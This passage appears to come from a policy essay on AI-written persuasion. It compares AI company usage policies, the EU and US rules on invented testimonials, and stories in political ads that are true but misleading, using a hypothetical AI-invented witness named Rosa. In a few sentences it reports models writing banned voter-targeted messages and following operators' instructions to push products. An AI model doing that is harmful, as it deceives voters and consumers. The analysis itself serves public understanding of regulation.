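- **OpenAI** banned political campaigning and lobbying altogether in its usage policy of October 2025, along with using its services to manipulate or deceive people.
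- **Google**, in its December 2024 policy on generative AI, banned deceptive impersonation and passing off AI-made content as purely human work in order to deceive.

Anthropic's and Google's policies would probably let a campaign use their models to write a story about Rosa if it openly presented the story as fiction. OpenAI's policy would forbid even that. All three policies would forbid presenting her as a real witness.

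These policies work only if companies enforce them. In August 2023, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write messages urging particular groups of voters to support a candidate, months after OpenAI had banned such use. OpenAI exposed the Iranian network of invented journalists more than a year after the network's first articles appeared. A company can see a request but often cannot tell whether the person described in it exists. Users can also lie to its models, as the Zurich researchers did about consent.

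The companies also differ on sponsored answers. OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT tells people. Google labels the ads in its AI search results. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and product placement. These promises cover the companies' own products, but a shop that builds an assistant on one of their models can give it other instructions. In the book experiment, the models followed such instructions.

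### One witness, two endorsements

Suppose a torch maker has a language model write a testimonial from an invented customer, signed "Rosa, laundry worker": "I walk home along the river road at ten. Since I bought this torch, the vans slow down." Later, a council candidate's campaign uses the same invented woman: "The late bus got me home safely. I'm voting for the woman who fought for it." Staff at the company and the campaign publish the texts themselves, in paid ads.

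| Rule | Torch | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI manipulation | Probably not broken, since the harm is small | Probably not broken, since the harm is unclear |
| EU label for AI-written text | Perhaps needed, because the text makes a safety claim | Needed, unless someone properly reviews the text and takes responsibility for it |
| EU label for a realistic AI picture of Rosa | Needed | Needed |
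| EU consumer law | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| EU political advertising regulation | Does not apply | Allowed, if the ad identifies its sponsor |
| US federal rule on testimonials | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| US state laws on AI in elections | Do not apply | Usually allowed, because Rosa is not a real candidate |

The torch ad is easier to prohibit partly because courts in the United States give misleading commercial advertising no constitutional protection, while they give political speech the strongest protection. They fear that a government able to punish false claims about candidates might use that power against its critics. Punishing false claims about torches gives a government little power over its opponents.

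Regulators can also investigate a sale by asking the company for Rosa's order, without having to decide whether the torch really makes vans slow down. In principle, an election authority could similarly ask a campaign to show that its witness exists. That would be much less intrusive than judging the case for a late bus, but the authority might have to learn the identity of a real worker who feared losing her job if she spoke publicly. A US court might also treat inventing a voter as protected speech. If the campaign used Rosa to ask for donations, ordinary fraud law might apply, because the lie would then be a way to get money.

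### True stories that mislead

A ban on invented witnesses would not stop a campaign from printing a resident's true account of the only near miss with a van in ten years. Readers may conclude that such near misses are common, but a fact-checker would find no error in the account.

Advertising law partly covers persuasion through stories. In its guidance on endorsements, the FTC assumes that a customer's story implies that other customers can expect similar results. An advertiser featuring someone who lost 20 kilograms on a diet must have evidence that this is typical or clearly state how much people generally lose. The advertiser is responsible for what the story implies as well as what it states. EU consumer law can have a similar effect, because even accurate information can legally count as misleading.

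The approach works best when the story suggests something measurable. It is less useful for a torch that made Rosa "feel safe", since no statistic can establish how safe a buyer should feel. It is even harder to apply to openly fictional stories, which make no claims about real people but can still shape readers' beliefs about the world. A campaign could also tell a language model to leave out anything a fact-checker could look up. The story might be less persuasive, given how well facts have worked in political conversations, but it would be almost impossible to prove false.

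If the rule on typical results applied to politics, a campaign that told a story about a late-shift worker nearly being hit on the road would have to say how often such near misses happen. But people disagree about what to count. The council might report one collision in ten years, while the workers might count every night they had to step off the road. If officials decided which figure was right, a council that wants to save money on buses could end up judging stories that criticize it.

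When political ads are public, opponents can see the stories in them and respond with their own figures. The EU's political advertising regulation provides for a public archive of online political ads. Such an archive would probably miss a story that a chatbot tells one voter in a private conversation, so opponents could not answer it.
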